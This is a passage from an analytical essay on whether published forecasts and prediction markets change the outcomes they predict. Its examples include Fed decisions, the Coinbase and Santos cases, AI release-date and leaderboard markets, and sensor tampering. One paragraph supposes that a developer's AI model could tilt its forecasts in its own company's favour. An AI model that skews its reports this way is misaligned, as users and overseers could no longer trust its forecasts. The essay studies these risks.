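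However, the bond market gave Trump a reason to change course by showing that the tariffs were making it more expensive for the government to borrow, not by forecasting a pause. A published 70% chance of a pause would not have raised borrowing costs, and might have reduced the pressure by calming investors. By May, some investors were betting that Trump would retreat whenever markets fell, a strategy that became known as the "TACO trade", for "Trump always chickens out". If enough people bet this way, prices fall less after each new threat, and he has less reason to retreat. This is close to the problem Bond and Goldstein describe.

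### Could Kalshi or an AI forecast add anything?

Policymakers already had futures prices and surveys of economists before Kalshi existed, so its odds matter only if they add new information. In *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (2026), Anthony Diercks, Jared Katz and Jonathan Wright compared Kalshi's forecasts with these older sources. They found that the outcome Kalshi traders considered most likely on the day before each Fed meeting in the sample was always correct. They also found that Kalshi's inflation forecasts did well, and they consider the market's forecasts useful to policymakers. Diercks works at the Fed's Board of Governors, so at least one member of its staff studies these odds.

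Kalshi shows a probability for each possible outcome, while a futures price gives only an average. An expected rise of 25 basis points could mean traders are sure of a quarter-point rise, or that they think no change and a half-point rise are equally likely. Policymakers who want to avoid surprises would like to know which, although interest rate options contain similar information.

Kalshi probably adds little information about whether rates will change. EconoTimes' *Kalshi prices 91% chance of Fed holding rates steady on Oct. 28* (2026) reports that Kalshi's prices on October 23 implied a 91% chance of no change at the October meeting, almost the same as the 90.6% in market pricing on the day of the decision. If someone pushed Kalshi's price well away from futures prices, traders could profit from the gap, and Fed staff who compared the two would notice it.

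An AI forecast has even less influence on the Fed's fear of surprises. An unexpected decision disrupts markets because investors have bet on a different one, and a forecast that nobody has traded on creates no such bets. Suppose futures put the chance of a rate rise at 34%, an AI system publishes 60%, and the committee gives the AI forecast a weight of 5% when judging what people expect. The committee's estimate of the chance people expect then goes up by 1.3 percentage points. With an exposure of 0.25, as in the earlier example, the true chance of a rate rise goes up by about 0.3 points.

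AI forecasts could matter more as information about the economy. If Fed officials came to trust an AI system's inflation forecasts more than their own, a published forecast of 3% could lead them to raise interest rates. Publishing the forecast would then make a rate increase more likely and 3% inflation less likely.

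## What happens when one person decides the answer and can read the odds?

A Fed rate decision needs a majority of 12 members, and most of them have firm economic reasons for their votes. Many other forecasting questions depend on one person, who may not care much about the answer. If that person sees a forecast and believes it, audience reach is complete, even if nobody else reads it. Outcome elasticity can be very high, because that person chooses the outcome.

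### Which questions depend on one person

| Question | Who decides | What else limits the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will she say a certain word in a speech? | The speaker | Almost nothing |
| Will he attend an event? | The guest | Travel, an invitation |
| Will the president pardon someone? | The president | Political cost |
| Will a minister resign? | The minister | Loss of the job, pressure from colleagues |
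| Will someone run for office? | The candidate | Money, filing deadlines |
| Will the president appoint a certain judge? | The president | Senate confirmation |
| Will a company, such as an AI developer, launch a product this month? | Usually the chief executive | Whether the product is ready |
| Will two companies merge? | Both boards, often led by their chief executives | Shareholders, regulators |

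Questions near the top of the table are generally more open to influence. A forecast can change a decision only if the reasons for and against it are nearly balanced. That is plausible when a speaker is choosing whether to add a word, since adding it sacrifices nothing. A minister who resigns loses her job, so a forecast would matter only if she was already close to leaving.

AI forecasts have a small public audience, but this limits their influence less here than it does in elections. If a chief executive asks an AI system how likely her company is to complete a merger, the forecast reaches one of the few people whose decisions affect the outcome.

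### The Coinbase earnings call

Contracts on what a person will say are called mention markets. Struct's *Will Leavitt say NATO during the next press briefing* lists a typical one, about White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt, with 35 traders and about $10,000 in trading. The contract's rules count any use of the word, regardless of context, so Leavitt could settle the question without making a point about NATO.

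The best-known case involves Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange. Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket bet on which words its executives would use in their quarterly call with investors on October 30, 2025. After the last question, chief executive Brian Armstrong said he had been "a little distracted because I was tracking the prediction market." According to Coinbase's *Q3 25 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), he then added the words Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3 to make sure they got in before the call ended.

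Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) put the betting at $84,000. Legal Sports Report's *Predictions Integrity Questioned As Coinbase CEO Reads Markets* splits this into more than $80,000 on Kalshi and roughly $4,000 on Polymarket. The amount that changed hands because of Armstrong's list was probably smaller, since these figures are trading volume and Coinbase executives had very likely said "Bitcoin" before he did.

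The cause is unusually clear because Armstrong explained what he was doing as he did it. He wrote afterwards that it "happened spontaneously when someone on our team dropped a link in the chat."

However, Armstrong seems to have reacted to the list of words, not to their odds. If he would have said "Web3" whether its price was 10 cents or 90, then exposure was zero, because he was responding to the question being asked and not to the published probability. A forecaster who foresaw the joke could have published a high number and been right. The case is strong evidence that a speaker can see a market and settle it at will, but weaker evidence that a different forecast would have changed the result.

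### George Santos and the State of the Union

In the best-documented case from 2026, the person who decided the outcome also traded on it. Kalshi offered a contract on whether George Santos, a former congressman, would attend the president's State of the Union address on February 24. Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* (2026) summarises the findings of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US agency that regulates prediction markets.

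Santos began buying "yes" contracts on February 12. Early on February 22, he asked his followers on X whether he should wear a serious suit or a bedazzled one to the speech. The price of "yes" rose sharply within hours, and he sold all his contracts at a profit. The next day he posted that his trip had become "a nightmare", and the price fell. Hours later he posted a video insisting that he would attend, and the price rose again. About 40 minutes after posting it, he started buying "no". On the day of the speech, he wrote that "watching SOTU from an airport tv was not part of the plan", and sold his "no" contracts at a profit too.

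George Santos settled with the CFTC on July 31. He agreed to give up about $17,500 in profits, pay a $17,500 fine and accept a three-year trading ban. Marcelo (2026) reports in *George Santos agrees to $35,000 settlement in federal probe over Kalshi trades* that he did not admit wrongdoing. In August, Kalshi banned him permanently and imposed a penalty of $71,356, four times the profit it had calculated. Kalshi's *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action* (2026) describes some of his statements as false or misleading.

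These findings cover Santos's effect on the price and don't establish that he missed the speech because of his bets. A traveller stuck at an airport might have missed it anyway. Still, by the final day he stood to gain from staying away, and only he could have known how much that mattered to him.

### When the cause is only presumed

In January 2026, traders on Kalshi put the chance that a White House briefing would last more than 65 minutes at 98%. Press secretary Karoline Leavitt ended it about 30 seconds before that mark. Raw Story's *Leavitt's abrupt stage exit triggers 'insider trading' accusations in prediction markets* reports the traders' anger, but the early finish doesn't show that she knew about the market. Even if 98% was exactly right, about one such briefing in 50 would end early, and people are much more likely to notice when that happens.

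In 2017, a firm called Delphi Analytica, whose website was only weeks old, published a poll of the Michigan Senate race that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of the sitting senator, Debbie Stabenow, by 30% to 26%. Nobody could tell whether the firm had really conducted the poll. On PredictIt, the price of a Stabenow victory fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before closing the day at 70. Kid Rock shared the results, and soon afterwards he said he would take a "hard look" at running.

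*Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* quotes FiveThirtyEight's view that the poll "may have" made Kid Rock consider a run more seriously. The caution is justified because he had promoted a "Kid Rock for US Senate" website on July 12, two days before the poll supposedly began, so the idea came first. He never ran. At most, the poll prolonged his interest in a campaign, and there is no evidence that it changed his decision.

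President Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 election was a much more important decision. Traders had been betting on whether he would withdraw, and politicians and journalists could see the odds. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) concludes that the market was part of the information around the decision, but that the evidence doesn't show whether it hastened his withdrawal. He was also under pressure from polls, donors and senior Democrats, and the odds rose partly because traders could see that pressure.

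### Why the direction is hard to predict

A person who decides the outcome and reads a forecast of it may want to have fun with the forecast, make money from it, appear consistent, defy it, or learn from it. Most of these motives could push the outcome either way.

Armstrong said every word on the list because it amused him. Another executive might have found it funnier to avoid those words, for example by talking about cryptocurrency for an hour without saying "blockchain".

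How money affects the decision depends on what the decider already owns. Suppose a contract on whether a senator will attend a dinner trades at 90 cents, and she doesn't care whether she goes. If she spends $1,000 on "yes" and attends, she gains about $111. If she spends it on "no", at 10 cents a contract, and stays at home, she gains $9,000. In a small market her own buying would move the price, so she would gain less. The higher the forecast, the more she can gain by proving it wrong, so exposure is negative. But if she bought "yes" last week at 30 cents, she gains by attending whatever the forecast is now. Santos held a "yes" position and a "no" position within three days.

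The wish to look consistent can be strong. In an experiment Steven Sherman published in 1980, 31% of people who had first predicted whether they would volunteer for a charity agreed to do so when later asked, compared with 4% of those who had made no prediction. Later studies of this kind have typically found smaller effects. The people in these studies were living up to their own predictions, though, and a published forecast comes from someone else. If a politician has promised to run, a 90% forecast that she will may make it embarrassing to back out, but a 20% forecast may make her determined to show that she keeps her word.

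Defiance is simpler, since it always moves the decision away from the forecast. In *Reactance to Recommendations* (2004), Gavan Fitzsimons and Donald Lehmann found that unsolicited advice that contradicted people's first impressions could make them deliberately choose the opposite. The study looked at consumers choosing products, so it is only indirect evidence about public figures reading their own odds. But a leader who values being unpredictable could well react the same way.

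A forecaster can therefore know that a question is exposed without knowing whether the exposure is positive or negative. Suppose a speaker has a 50% chance of using a word, and the forecaster publishes 70%. The true chance rises to 60% if she likes to go along with forecasts, with an exposure of 0.5, and falls to 40% if she likes to defy them, with an exposure of −0.5. A forecaster that thinks both types are equally common expects 50% whatever number it publishes, even though each speaker reacts strongly.

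A forecaster who doesn't know how a speaker will react to a forecast can't deliberately steer the outcome. A researcher who averaged over many speakers would find no effect, and might wrongly conclude that forecasts can't influence these questions. But a press secretary gives many briefings, and someone who forecasts each of them could gradually learn how she reacts.

### Do managers learn from share prices?

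The direction of a forecast's influence is easier to predict when the person deciding is trying to learn from it, because good news about an option usually makes people more likely to choose it. But she often learns little from a forecast of her own decision, since she knows her intentions better than the forecaster does. She can learn more from a forecast of what will happen if she goes ahead.

Share prices provide such a forecast when a company announces a merger. If investors think the buyer is paying too much, its shares fall while its managers can still cancel. In *Do Insiders Learn from Outsiders?* (2005), Yuanzhi Luo found that the market's reaction to an announcement helped predict whether the companies later completed the deal, even after accounting for investors' own guesses about completion. *Do Managers Listen to the Market?* (2008), by James Kau, James Linck and Paul Rubin, likewise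 found that managers were more likely to cancel after a bad reaction, especially where their pay depended more on performance or large shareholders could watch them closely. This suggests some managers gave in to shareholder pressure and did not necessarily learn anything from the reaction.

The main objection is that investors and managers may react to the same facts. Coca-Cola's shares fell in November 2000 after news that it was negotiating to buy Quaker Oats, and its board rejected the deal within days. But the board included Warren Buffett, who could have decided that Quaker's price was too high without looking at Coca-Cola's share price.

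An invented example shows how misleading the pattern can be. Suppose 20 out of 100 announced mergers are overpriced. Investors mark down the buyer's shares in 16 of these 20 and, by mistake, in 8 of the other 80. Managers never look at the share price, but on the advice of their own advisers they cancel half of the overpriced deals and 5% of the others.

| Reaction | Deals | Cancelled, on average | Share cancelled |
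|---|---|---|---|
| Shares fall | 24 | 8.4 | 35% |
| Shares don't fall | 76 | 5.6 | 7% |

Cancellation is nearly five times as common after a fall, although prices had no influence on anyone.

To separate the two explanations, researchers need price changes unrelated to a company's prospects. When investors withdraw money from a mutual fund, the fund has to sell shares, which can push down the share prices of healthy companies. In *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (2012), Alex Edmans, Itay Goldstein and Wei Jiang used this selling to estimate that a fall in a company's valuation from the upper quartile to the lower one raised its chance of becoming a takeover target by 7 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 6%.

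This would be a large effect, but Malcolm Wardlaw showed in 2020 that the usual measure of forced selling is partly calculated from the share's own return, so it doesn't fully exclude price changes caused by real news. The takeover study also concerns companies that became targets, and a low share price directly makes a company cheaper to buy, which a published probability doesn't do.

Managers probably take some notice of market reactions, but the studies don't show how much of the pattern comes from learning. The closest parallel among AI forecasts is a forecast of a decision's consequences, such as a 30% chance that a merger will raise profits within three years. A chief executive who trusted that forecast might well cancel the merger. A forecast that she is 90% likely to complete the merger would give her much less reason to change her mind.

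### New rules on trading by people who control outcomes

US regulators and exchanges paid much more attention to this problem in 2026. On February 25, Kalshi announced two disciplinary cases. No US-regulated exchange had previously taken action against anyone for alleged manipulation of an event contract, according to JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance*. In one case, Kalshi fined a candidate for governor of California $2,246.36 and suspended him for five years for trading on his own candidacy. The CFTC issued an advisory the same day, and Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users* explains that trading may break exchange rules or federal law if the trader can directly or indirectly influence the outcome.

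Insider-trading law fits poorly when the bettor decides the outcome. It generally covers people who misuse information they have a duty to protect, and Akin Gump points out that Santos could not misappropriate his own travel plans from himself. The CFTC therefore charged him with manipulation, its first such charge over a prediction market. Insider-trading law fits an aide better. In July, ABC News reported that President Trump's teleprompter operator had won more than $100,000 by betting on the wording of Trump's speeches. The operator allegedly knew the wording in advance but did not choose it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump's teleprompter operator on unpaid leave for alleged prediction market bets* (2026) adds that Kalshi had recently begun requiring users to disclose where they work.

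The Senate banned senators and their staff from trading on prediction markets. As of June, House members and executive branch employees could still do so, according to *Coming to an election near you* (Motta and Ralston, 2026).

Regulators then examined the questions themselves. Exchanges can list most contracts without prior approval if they certify that the contracts are not "readily susceptible to manipulation". In August, NPR's *Feds probe 'mention markets' amid White House Kalshi controversy* reported that the CFTC was reviewing mention markets and that Kalshi had removed those on sports broadcasts. Kalshi kept the ones on political events and earnings calls, where the speakers are often more powerful. Polymarket offered mention markets only on its overseas site, which the CFTC does not regulate.

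On September 22, CFTC staff published an advisory on contracts about whether a person will say certain words, attend an event or interact with someone. Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks* reports that platforms must address the heightened risk of manipulation before listing these contracts. Another CFTC rule will make exchanges collect data on traders' identities, with new reporting requirements from January 29, 2027 (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026). This should make it easier to spot people who trade on outcomes they decide, at least if they trade under their own names.

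These measures mostly address money, which is one of the five motives. Someone who doesn't trade can still read the odds and act on them for fun or out of defiance. The measures also do little about an AI forecast published outside a market, unless someone bets on the same question.

Kalshi's rule is broader than federal law. It bans trading by anyone with influence on the outcome, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence". Read literally, it would stop voters from betting on their own elections and a company from trading on a question that its AI system's published forecasts could influence.

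## Can forecasts about AI companies, model releases and benchmarks affect them?

Traders and AI systems now forecast many decisions by AI companies, such as when OpenAI will release its next model. These questions look unusually open to influence because a few people at each company decide much of the answer, they have good reason to follow forecasts about their industry, and moving a release by a few days can do the company very little harm. But most of the evidence shows only that companies could respond to forecasts, not that they have.

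### What traders bet on

Release dates are the simplest example. 商傳媒's *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世？* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, puts Polymarket's mid-August odds of OpenAI releasing GPT-6, also known as Astra, at about 59% by September 15 and about 72% by the end of September. The market resolves according to the release date OpenAI announces, so the company controls both the event and the resolution source.

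Polymarket also has a monthly question on which company has the best AI model. In mid-October, traders gave Google a 70% chance, Anthropic 23% and OpenAI less than 1%, according to 吳 (2026), in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*. The rules define "best" narrowly. In the February version, listed in Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of February?*, the winner was the company with the highest score on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard of user votes, at noon Eastern time on February 28. Accrue's *Which company has the #1 AI model end of February?* used the same leaderboard at the same moment, but with "style control" switched on, a setting that adjusts for features such as an answer's length and formatting. The two questions could therefore have had different winners. In the version for the end of 2026, alphabetical order is the final tie-break, so Google would beat xAI, according to Polymarket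 Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*

Kalshi has a contract on which company will lead the coding table of LiveBench, a set of automatically scored tests, at 10 a.m. Eastern time on December 31, 2026. Later corrections to the table don't count. According to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), Anthropic led in late August with 85.99 points to OpenAI's 83.94, and the contract on Anthropic cost nearly 60 cents. A panel of eight forecasters disagreed with the market, giving Anthropic a 35% chance and OpenAI 36.7%.

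Other questions concern money or law. On Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, traders gave a 65.5% chance that the company would be worth $1.50–1.75 trillion when it goes public, the most likely of the ranges offered. Investors largely determine that valuation, and legislators decide whether an AI law passes, so forecasts could affect these outcomes in much the same way as the asset prices and government policies covered in earlier sections.

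### Do people at AI companies read the odds?

Some employees follow prediction markets closely enough to bet on them. OpenAI fired one after an internal investigation found that the employee had used confidential company information on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes the original report in Wired, adds that OpenAI's policies forbid such trading but the company did not identify the employee or the trades. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports a wider pattern of 77 suspicious positions in 60 wallets, including some on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video model Sora, though this doesn't prove that the wallets' owners worked at OpenAI.

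Prosecutors allege that Michele Spagnuolo, a security engineer at Google, risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million in profit, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*. He was the first employee of a public company to be charged with insider trading on a prediction market, according to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026). Google put him on leave and said it was helping investigators. In September he asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

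ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026) reports that Spagnuolo allegedly bet on which people Google would name as its most searched of 2025, including a singer whose chances traders had put near zero. These bets were not about AI. He allegedly knew the results from internal data, but nothing suggests that he changed them. An employee who bets on a release date might be able to delay the release. That would be a more serious problem, but none of these reports describes anyone doing so.

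Exchanges prohibit some of this trading. The rules in Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?* exclude people who work for the organisation that runs the leaderboard and anyone with important non-public information.

AI companies can also publish forecasts themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI started showing Kalshi's odds on World Cup matches inside ChatGPT (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT*). OpenAI has little influence over football, but if it added questions about AI, it would show users odds on its own decisions.

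Someone who asks ChatGPT when OpenAI will release its next model gets a forecast from a system that OpenAI trained. The company could bias such forecasts in its own favour, either deliberately or by accident through its training data. Systems that combine several companies' models reduce this risk. Cassi, a leading AI forecaster described in Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, uses an ensemble of models and has another model produce the final forecast. If five models' forecasts are averaged, one that overestimates its own developer's chances by 20 percentage points changes the result by only four. But a bias in the model that produces the final forecast could have a larger effect.

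### Would a company move a release date?

Small changes to a schedule can have a large effect on the outcome of a question with a fixed deadline. Suppose a company plans a release for the day of the deadline, and releases usually happen within about ten days of the plan, early or late. If a forecast persuades the company to move the planned date two days earlier, the chance of meeting the deadline rises by about 8 percentage points, by the normal-curve formula used earlier for share prices (0.4 × 2 / 10 = 0.08).

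A forecast of a rival's release could have a similar effect. A company that expects a rival to launch on Thursday might launch on Wednesday to get the attention first, or wait a month to avoid the comparison. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Even if OpenAI chose the date for that reason, it didn't need a forecast, because Google had announced the conference long before.

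The odds on GPT-6's release date seem to have followed OpenAI's announcement. In July, traders put the chance of a release by September 30 at about 78%. On August 7, OpenAI said it had slowed the release because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. By mid-August the odds had fallen to about 72%. The high published probability evidently didn't stop OpenAI from announcing a delay, although one case can't show whether the odds affected the delay's length.

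Governments can also override a company's schedule. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, suspended it three days later because of US export controls, and brought it back on July 1, as 商傳媒 reports. A forecast is more likely to affect the release date when the model is ready, regulators have no objection and the company is choosing between two dates in the same week.

A forecast's explanation may influence a company more than its probability does. Seven of the eight LiveBench panellists pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family had no model under its Codex coding brand, and thought releasing one was among the most likely ways for the lead to change. A manager who read this would learn what might win the contest, whatever odds the panel gave. OpenAI presumably knew about this gap already, but a smaller company might learn something new from such an analysis.

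### Forecasts that become targets

Moore's law is the best-known technology forecast that may have helped make itself come true. In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) argues that the prediction became a self-fulfilling prophecy. Moore came to a similar view. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes him describing his law as something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

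A shared forecast could have this effect because many companies have to be ready at the same time. A new generation of chips requires new machines, materials and design software from different suppliers. A supplier has no customers if it finishes two years early, and loses them to a competitor if it finishes two years late. If everyone expects the next generation in two years, each company has a reason to aim for that date. The industry later made these expectations explicit in roadmaps. SEMATECH, a consortium of US chip makers, produced the first semiconductor roadmaps in 1987, according to *International Technology Roadmaps*, and in the early 1990s a national roadmap was meant to keep research in all the related technologies in step with Moore's law.

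This is good evidence that companies used the forecast as a target, but weaker evidence that chips improved faster as a result. Competition alone might have produced a similar trend, and nobody can observe the same industry without Moore's law. The 1975 revision also shows that the technology limited the target. If announcing a target were enough, the industry could have kept doubling every year, which means a 1,024-fold increase in a decade, rather than every two years, which means a 32-fold increase.

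The closest parallel in AI is probably data centre construction. Chip makers, power companies and AI developers have to commit money years in advance, and each needs to know how much the others expect to build. A widely believed forecast of demand could help them coordinate. The parallel is weaker for a benchmark score, since one company can improve its score without waiting for the rest of the industry.

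Revenue forecasts could put more direct pressure on AI companies that go public, because missing analysts' expectations tends to lower the share price. In a 2005 study, John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed about 400 US financial executives. Most said they would delay a new project to meet an earnings target, even if this slightly reduced the company's value. The survey was not about AI companies and relied on what executives said they would do, but it suggests that managers sometimes change real decisions to match a published number.

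### How easily can someone move a leaderboard?

On Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, receives answers from two models whose names are hidden, and votes for the better answer. The site turns these votes into ratings. A 100-point lead means users are expected to prefer the higher-rated model in about 64% of comparisons, excluding ties.

A company can raise its rating without a better model by testing several versions in private and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena allowed a small group of favoured companies to do this, and that Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period it covered. In its simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered several versions of their own on the real site and found that even a few could produce large gains.

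Part of such a gain can be luck. If a company submits ten identical copies of a model, and random variation in the votes typically moves each score by five points, the highest score will be about eight points too high on average. This is because the largest of ten normally distributed errors is typically about 1.5 times the usual error. More votes would gradually remove this advantage, but a question that resolves at noon on a particular day could resolve before then. The 100-point gain in the simulations must come from versions whose scores differ by much more than this.

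Companies can also train a model to suit the leaderboard. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that some models may fit the formats and subjects popular on Chatbot Arena too closely, which would raise their scores more than their ability at other work. Traders could try to help the company they bet on by voting for its model, if they can recognise its style despite the hidden names.

LiveBench doesn't rely on votes, and it regularly rewrites its questions so that models can't memorise the answers. But a release shortly before the deadline can still change the leader. Unusually, all nine Kalshi contracts become worthless if a company that Kalshi hasn't listed takes first place. In August, Abacus.AI, an unlisted company, held fifth place with a model it had adapted from another company's. The panel put the chance of an unlisted winner at 9.5%.

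Outcome elasticity is high because companies have several ways to improve their rankings. But this evidence doesn't show that forecasts motivated any company to do so. A high ranking attracts customers and investors, so companies would want one even if nobody bet on the result. Researchers could look for an effect of forecasts by checking whether companies submit more versions just before large markets resolve than at other times. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

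### Did "Situational Awareness" and "AI 2027" change what happened?

Long-range forecasts of AI have much more time to affect events. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a series of essays arguing that AI could match human experts by 2027 and that companies would build enormous data centres to achieve this. Some people who write about AI safety think the essays helped bring about Stargate, the $500 billion data centre project that OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House in January 2025. They argue that the essays persuaded some Republicans to take AI seriously, making a White House launch more likely.

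The essays were probably not why OpenAI wanted to build Stargate, though they may have increased political support for the project. In March 2024, before the essays appeared, The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a $100 billion supercomputer, also called Stargate. AI companies also wanted more computing power because larger models had worked better and customers were paying for them.

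"AI 2027", published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and governments race to control them. The following month, US Vice President JD Vance said that he had read it. This is unusually good evidence that a forecast reached a senior policymaker, but there is no clear evidence that the scenario changed a particular policy. Any effect could go in either direction, since one reader might conclude that the race is too dangerous and another that the United States has to win it.

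### What past forecasts of AI progress can tell us

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked about 18 months of forecasts and found that most were too low. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. This suggests that published expectations don't strongly shape AI progress, since progress should otherwise have stayed close to them.

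| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

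Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

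The FrontierMath result gives a rough limit on how far the forecasts could have held scores down. Suppose, as in Chan's formula, that the final score is a weighted average of the published forecast (with weight α) and the score models would have reached without it. With a forecast of 32% and a result of 94%, the score without the forecast would have been (94 − 32α) / (1 − α). That score can't exceed 100%, so α can be at most about 0.09. In this model, a forecast ten points lower could have reduced the final score by at most about one point.

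The limit is much weaker for timing. If low expectations had made investors slightly more cautious and delayed progress by two months, so that FrontierMath scores reached 94% in September instead of July, Todd's comparison would not reveal the delay. Low forecasts could also have encouraged some researchers to prove the forecasters wrong. The test is also weak evidence about forecasts that AI companies trust, because their staff may never have seen most of these forecasts or may have had better information.

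Some forecasts were much closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, against an actual score of 40.7%. In the same survey, the median forecast for the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench was 20 points too low. A simpler explanation than influence is that forecasters extrapolated the FrontierMath trend well and the Cybench trend badly.

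The same caution applies to "AI 2027". Todd says events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, citing *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which is from the same authors. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. If companies had treated $38 billion as a target, their revenue might have ended up closer to it.

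Company leaders were also fairly accurate. Todd found that events they predicted within six months typically happened within six to 18 months. Their forecasts are hard to use as evidence of influence, because an executive who says that a model will arrive by summer may be describing a plan. The company might then have released the model just as quickly if the executive had said nothing in public.

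## Can the measurement that settles a question be moved?

The source that settles a question can be wrong, or can change while the event it measures stays the same. An AI company can climb a leaderboard by privately testing many versions of a model, even if it hasn't built a better one. Warming an airport thermometer can raise the day's official high without changing the weather. Forecasters are scored on the reported measurement, so even a question about something nobody controls may be open to influence.

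How easily someone can change a reading depends on what produces it.

| Resolution source | What could change the reading |
|---|---|
| Search or streaming rank | Readers look up the person or play the song; software generates fake plays |
| View or post count | Readers watch the video; the person posts more often |
| Review score | A few extra reviews, real or fake |
| Single sensor | Someone heats, moves or blocks it |
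| News report | The reporter makes a mistake or gives in to pressure |
| Map | An editor redraws a line |
| Vote of token holders | Large holders vote for the side they bet on |
| Closing price | Someone buys or sells just before the close |

### Searches, plays and reviews

Search rankings, streaming charts and view counts all measure attention, and a forecast can attract attention. Someone who reads that an unfamiliar singer has a 60% chance of being the most searched musician of the month may well search for her name. That search counts even if the reader doubts the forecast. It isn't fraud, because the question is about how many people searched. For questions like this, changing the measurement usually means changing the event itself.

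Suppose the singer is heading for 500,000 searches and her closest rival for 520,000. If a million people read the forecast, she takes the lead once slightly more than 2% of them look her up. If the forecast names both singers, some readers will look up the rival instead, so the singer's extra searches must exceed the rival's by more than 20,000.

Part of this effect would occur at any published probability, because even a forecast of 5% introduces the singer to readers. Exposure covers only the part that depends on the probability. A surprising 60% probably makes more people curious than 5% does, so exposure is likely to be positive, and larger for obscure singers than for famous ones.

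Two experiments with displayed popularity suggest that such effects can last. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts let about 12,000 people listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw inverted download counts, which made the least popular songs look the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although the very best songs eventually recovered. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a news site a single fake up-vote, which raised their final ratings by 25% on average, while users corrected fake down-votes. Neither experiment tested a forecast, but a high published probability is also a sign that something is popular, or soon will be.

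Review scores can be easier to move because fewer people produce them. If 45 of a film's 50 reviews are positive, its score is 90%, and one more negative review lowers it to 88%. How many times someone posts in a week depends on that person alone, much like the words in a speech.

### The Paris airport thermometer

In April 2026, Polymarket was settling bets on Paris's daily high temperature with readings from one automated weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. The readings jumped by 4°C on the evening of April 6 and by 5°C on the evening of April 15, and each spike became the day's high, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Euronews (2026) reported that the first rise took twelve minutes.

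One trader bet $119 that the temperature on April 15 would pass about 18°C and made a $21,398 profit. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) adds that the bet was 20 times the trader's usual size and that no other station in the area recorded the spike. Reports disagree about the total winnings. Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* (2026) gives about $34,000 for both days, while Euronews reports almost €30,000 for April 6 alone.

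Météo-France, the national weather service, filed a complaint with the airport police, citing "physical findings on one of our instruments" as well as the sensor data. This is good evidence of tampering, and the bets suggest a motive, but no public evidence shows that the trader touched the sensor. The hair dryer detail that made the story famous is an unverified online rumour. Police were still investigating in late April, and no arrest seems to have been reported since.

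Polymarket switched to a sensor at Le Bourget, another Paris airport. In July, France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block the site (Mamudi 2026, *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity*). Polymarket challenged the order in August (Dawson 2026, *Polymarket challenges French gambling regulator’s blocking action*). Those proceedings are separate from the police inquiry.

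### The missile report

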